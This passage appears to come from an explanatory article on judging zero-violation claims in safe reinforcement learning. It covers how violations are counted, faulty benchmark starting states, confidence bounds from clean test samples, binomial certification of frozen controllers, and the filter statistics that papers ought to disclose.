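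The early version already contained several reasons for doubt:

- The violation rate counted only steps on which the filter's own barrier was negative. That barrier covered the cart's position, so a step that broke any other limit did not count.
- The position limit was 0.2 m on either side of the centre, so the distance to the nearer limit can never exceed 0.2 m. Yet the paper gave the smallest barrier value as about 1.9 on one task and 1.8 on the other. Either the filter was enforcing a different limit or the figures were in other units.
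- A separate column listed the cost per episode. On the holding task it was 9.6 for the filtered policies and also 9.6 for plain SAC, which had a violation rate of 23%.
- The zero came from only ten test episodes for each of three seeds.

These points don't identify the mistake, but a reviewer could have raised all of them without running any code. The current version now uses a revised filter and 250 test episodes per task, and again has no unsafe CartPole episodes. It also adds a statistical test of each finished controller.

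### What counts as a violation

Violations can look rare or common depending on whether they are counted per step or per episode. With the filter on, the Walker policies broke the speed limit on 2.4% of steps, but 80% of episodes contained at least one such step. Which constraints are counted matters just as much. On Quadrotor 3D tracking, the filter's count of zero violations covered only the altitude floor, not the benchmark's other limits.

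A claim of zero violations may also depend on a threshold. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test policies from outside suppliers without seeing how the policies work. One of its policies, for a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, had no unsafe episodes in 10,000. But the paper counted an episode as unsafe only if its total cost exceeded 100. If each violating step costs 1, an episode with 100 violations would have counted as safe.

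A policy that commits no violations once trained may have committed some during training, and a count of zero early in training may not last. In the early version of their paper, Kushwaha and Biron compared several filter settings on Walker. After 150,000 steps, all of them looked safe because the robot had not yet learned to run fast. By a million steps, one setting had violations on 84.5% of steps.

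The reviewer also needs to know whether the agent completed its task, since an agent that ends every episode immediately has no violations. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds the safety limit. One of their simulated cars exceeded the safety limit in 3.7% of episodes and failed the task in 10.1%. It met their 5% target on safety alone, but 13.7% of its episodes failed in at least one way.

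### Starting states and faulty benchmarks

Suppose a benchmark starts the cart at 5 m/s, anywhere from 0 to 10 m from the wall. The cart needs 3.1 m to stop, so it crashes from about 31% of those starts whatever the filter does. An experimenter can reasonably leave these starts out and report zero violations for the rest, but has to state which ones.

Kushwaha and Biron found problems of this kind in the default settings of their benchmarks. Some defaults started episodes outside the limits, so a violation occurred before even a perfect filter could act. Others set a path that the system could not follow within the limits. An infeasible path can be a useful stress test, as in the lane and loop tasks of Yun and colleagues. But experimenters who don't notice that the path is infeasible may mistake a high return for good control when it comes from breaking the constraint.

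Faulty evaluation software has misled researchers elsewhere too. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) cites an audit of seven robot-manipulation benchmarks in which fixing the success-checking code reversed the rankings of methods. It also cites a project that subtracts the cost already present in the initial state from another benchmark's scores. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, document four defects in widely used software for safe reinforcement learning and simulated driving. All four produced invalid results without an error message, and in one case the supposedly held-out scenarios were training scenarios.

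One quick check is to run a simple fallback, such as full braking, from the same starting states. If the fallback has violations too, the reviewer should look at the starting states before drawing conclusions about any method.

### Proof, verification or sample

In Yun and colleagues' lane test, neither PS2-RL nor plain SAC with a penalty of 1,000 had a violation in 10,000 episodes. The two results are equally strong as statistical evidence, but only PS2-RL has a proof.

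The reviewer then has to check the proof's assumptions. This proof assumes an exact model, a starting state from which the backup policy can recover, and a control rate fast enough to keep the system safe between checks. For a real quadrotor, each assumption would need its own evidence.

Sometimes the paper itself shows that an assumption fails. The early version of Kushwaha and Biron's paper described the CartPole result as formal safety at every step. Its theorem assumed that the model's error never exceeds the margin, but they had set the margin to cover 95% of recorded errors, so about one in twenty exceeded it.

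If the claim rests on formal verification, a reviewer should confirm that the verification program used the right dynamics and unsafe set, and that nobody has retrained the network since.

Without a proof or a verified barrier, a zero is a sample, and its value depends on its size.

### What a clean sample can show

If each episode has a probability p of being unsafe, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing n safe episodes in a row is

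(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a controller completes 300 independent episodes without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is 1.0% per episode. A controller that crashes in one episode out of 100 would still complete 300 episodes without a crash about 5% of the time.

| Episodes, none unsafe | Upper bound on the true unsafe rate |
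|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The first row applies to each policy in the early CartPole test. Pooling the three seeds gives 30 episodes, but the resulting bound applies only to the average of the three policies, and one of them could be much worse than the others.

When some episodes are unsafe, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding exact bound, which is the true rate at which seeing so few unsafe episodes would be improbable. GS and colleagues use it with 10,000 episodes per policy. Their bound for the four-legged robot with no unsafe episodes is 0.04%, slightly above the value in the last row of the table. They tested each policy under several noise settings and widened every bound so that they would all hold at once with 90% confidence.

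These calculations are valid only if the episodes are independent. The steps within one episode are not independent trials, because a cart that is close to violating a constraint at one step is usually still close at the next. Repeating an episode with the same starting state and random numbers also adds no evidence.

Episodes and training seeds need separate bounds. The lane test ran ten trained policies for 1,000 episodes each, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on any one policy's violation rate. The chance that another training run would produce an unsafe policy must be estimated from only ten samples, so its upper bound is 26% even if all ten policies are perfectly safe. The proof for PS2-RL also covers new training runs, but the penalty method has no comparable guarantee.

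### Certifying the finished controller

Kushwaha and Biron use the same statistics to choose the filter's margin. Their procedure tests the policy and the filter together, as one closed loop:

1. Freeze the policy, the barriers, the filter's dynamics model and every other setting except the margin.
2. Before testing, write down the candidate margins, the order in which to test them, the number of episodes, the acceptable risk and the acceptable probability of a false certificate.
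3. Run fresh episodes with the first candidate and count the unsafe ones.
4. Apply an exact binomial test. If the candidate passes, certify it and test the next one on new episodes.
5. Stop at the first failure. Any candidate that has already passed is available for use.

Suppose the acceptable risk is 5% of episodes and the acceptable error probability is also 5%. A controller whose true risk is exactly 5% has a 3.7% chance of producing at most one unsafe episode in 100, and an 11.8% chance of producing at most two. The limit for a 100-episode test is therefore one unsafe episode. The table gives the limits for longer tests and the chance that each of two controllers would pass.

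| Episodes | Unsafe episodes allowed | Chance of passing with a true risk of 5% | Chance of passing with a true risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 40% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.6% | 63% |
| 300 | 8 | 3.4% | 85% |

All three tests keep the error of issuing a bad certificate below 5%. A longer test mainly makes a good controller more likely to pass. With 100 episodes, a controller well within the limit fails the test more often than not.

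The stopping rule keeps the chance of certifying a candidate that is too risky to at most 5%, however many candidates are on the list. The designer can certify the first candidate whose true risk is too high, or any candidate after it, only if that first one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Without the rule, a designer could test ten margins that are all slightly too risky, on 100 episodes each, and keep whichever one passed. The chance that at least one would pass is about 31%.

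Extending a test after a bad result causes a similar problem. Suppose a designer checks the result after 100 episodes and, if the controller fails the test, continues to 200 and checks again. The second check raises to 5.3% the probability of wrongly passing a controller whose true risk is 5%. A third check at 300 raises it further.

On CartPole, wide margins can be the unsafe ones, so Kushwaha and Biron also tested the candidate margins in a second order. This gives an unsafe margin two chances to pass, which doubles the maximum chance of accepting one to 10%.

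The procedure needs no model of the dynamics because it only counts unsafe episodes. Any violations caused by a poor filter model or frequent use of slack are included in that count. The test episodes come from the controller that will be deployed, unlike the data used to compute a conformal margin.

### How many policies passed

Of the 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 received a certificate. Kushwaha and Biron also tested 120 baseline policies, of which 78 passed without a filter and 114 passed with one added afterwards.

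A filter made certification much more likely, but almost two-thirds of the baseline policies were certified without one. A certificate is therefore evidence that a controller is safe enough, but not that the filter made it safe.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the controller is still useful. On Walker, the filter could reliably keep the robot under its speed limit only with the certified margins, which cut the average return by seven-eighths, from 2,546 to 318.

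A 5% risk is also far from zero, since it allows one unsafe episode in 20. Certifying a risk of 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes, all of them safe. Certifying the one-in-a-billion standard of commercial aviation takes about 3 billion, so testing alone is infeasible at that level and designers need proofs or other engineering evidence.

Each certificate covers one frozen controller and one distribution of conditions, so further training or a different set of starting states requires a new test. Even a small change can take the system outside the tested conditions, as the quadrotor with 5% more mass shows.

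GS and colleagues deal with this by testing a grid of conditions and marking those in which the policy meets the target. One policy for a simulated point robot failed in 2.9% of episodes under normal conditions and about 3% with noise in its actions, counting both missed goals and unsafe episodes as failures. When they also added noise of the same relative size to its observations, it failed in 68%, a weakness the first two tests did not reveal.

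### What a paper should disclose

A violation rate needs a unit that users can apply. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends stating whether risk is per episode, per distance, per operating hour or per attempt at a task. The choice of unit makes a large difference for a machine that runs all day. If a ten-second episode has a 0.1% chance of a violation and episodes are independent, an hour of operation has about a 30% chance of at least one. The same survey advises keeping training violations, deployment violations and reward separate.

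For a system with a filter, a reviewer should also ask for:

- the intervention rate, meaning the share of steps on which the filter changed the action, and how large a change had to be to count
- the slack rate, meaning the share of steps on which the filter used slack, and how much it used
- every known constraint that the filter does not encode, with a violation count for each
- the results of the same policy with the filter off.

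A low intervention rate does not by itself show that a policy has learned the constraint, because a filter that enforces a limit far from where the system operates would also rarely intervene. In the early CartPole tracking test, the filter changed the action on about 0.02% of steps, and Kushwaha and Biron took this as a sign that the policy had learned the constraint.

Slack can mislead in the same way. In their early Walker experiment, one setting had violations on 84.5% of steps, but the filter intervened on only 6.2%. Its condition was usually impossible to satisfy, so it used slack and let the policy's actions through. In a less strict setting, the filter overrode the policy on 85% of steps and only 6.7% of steps had a violation, but the robot had hardly learned to walk and its return was about 26. Each setting was run with only one seed, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, neither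 the violation rate nor the intervention rate is enough on its own to distinguish the two failures.

*Towards Safe World Models* also recommends a timestamped log of every action replaced by the shield, takeover by a backup controller, safe stop and human intervention. The log matters for zero-violation claims because a person may have prevented the violations by using the emergency stop.

Results with the filter off show how much the controller's safety depends on it. If violations are much more common without the filter, as on the CartPole holding task, anyone deploying the controller has to plan for the filter failing. If the violation rate is near zero either way, the test conditions may have been too easy to show what the filter can do.

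Switching a component off doesn't always show whether it works as described. Tetteh and Fleming studied a driving agent whose training reward depended on a safety score from an image-and-text model. Training with the score seemed to reduce catastrophic episodes. They then replaced the score with a constant, which carries no information about hazards, and the catastrophe rate differed by 1.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.
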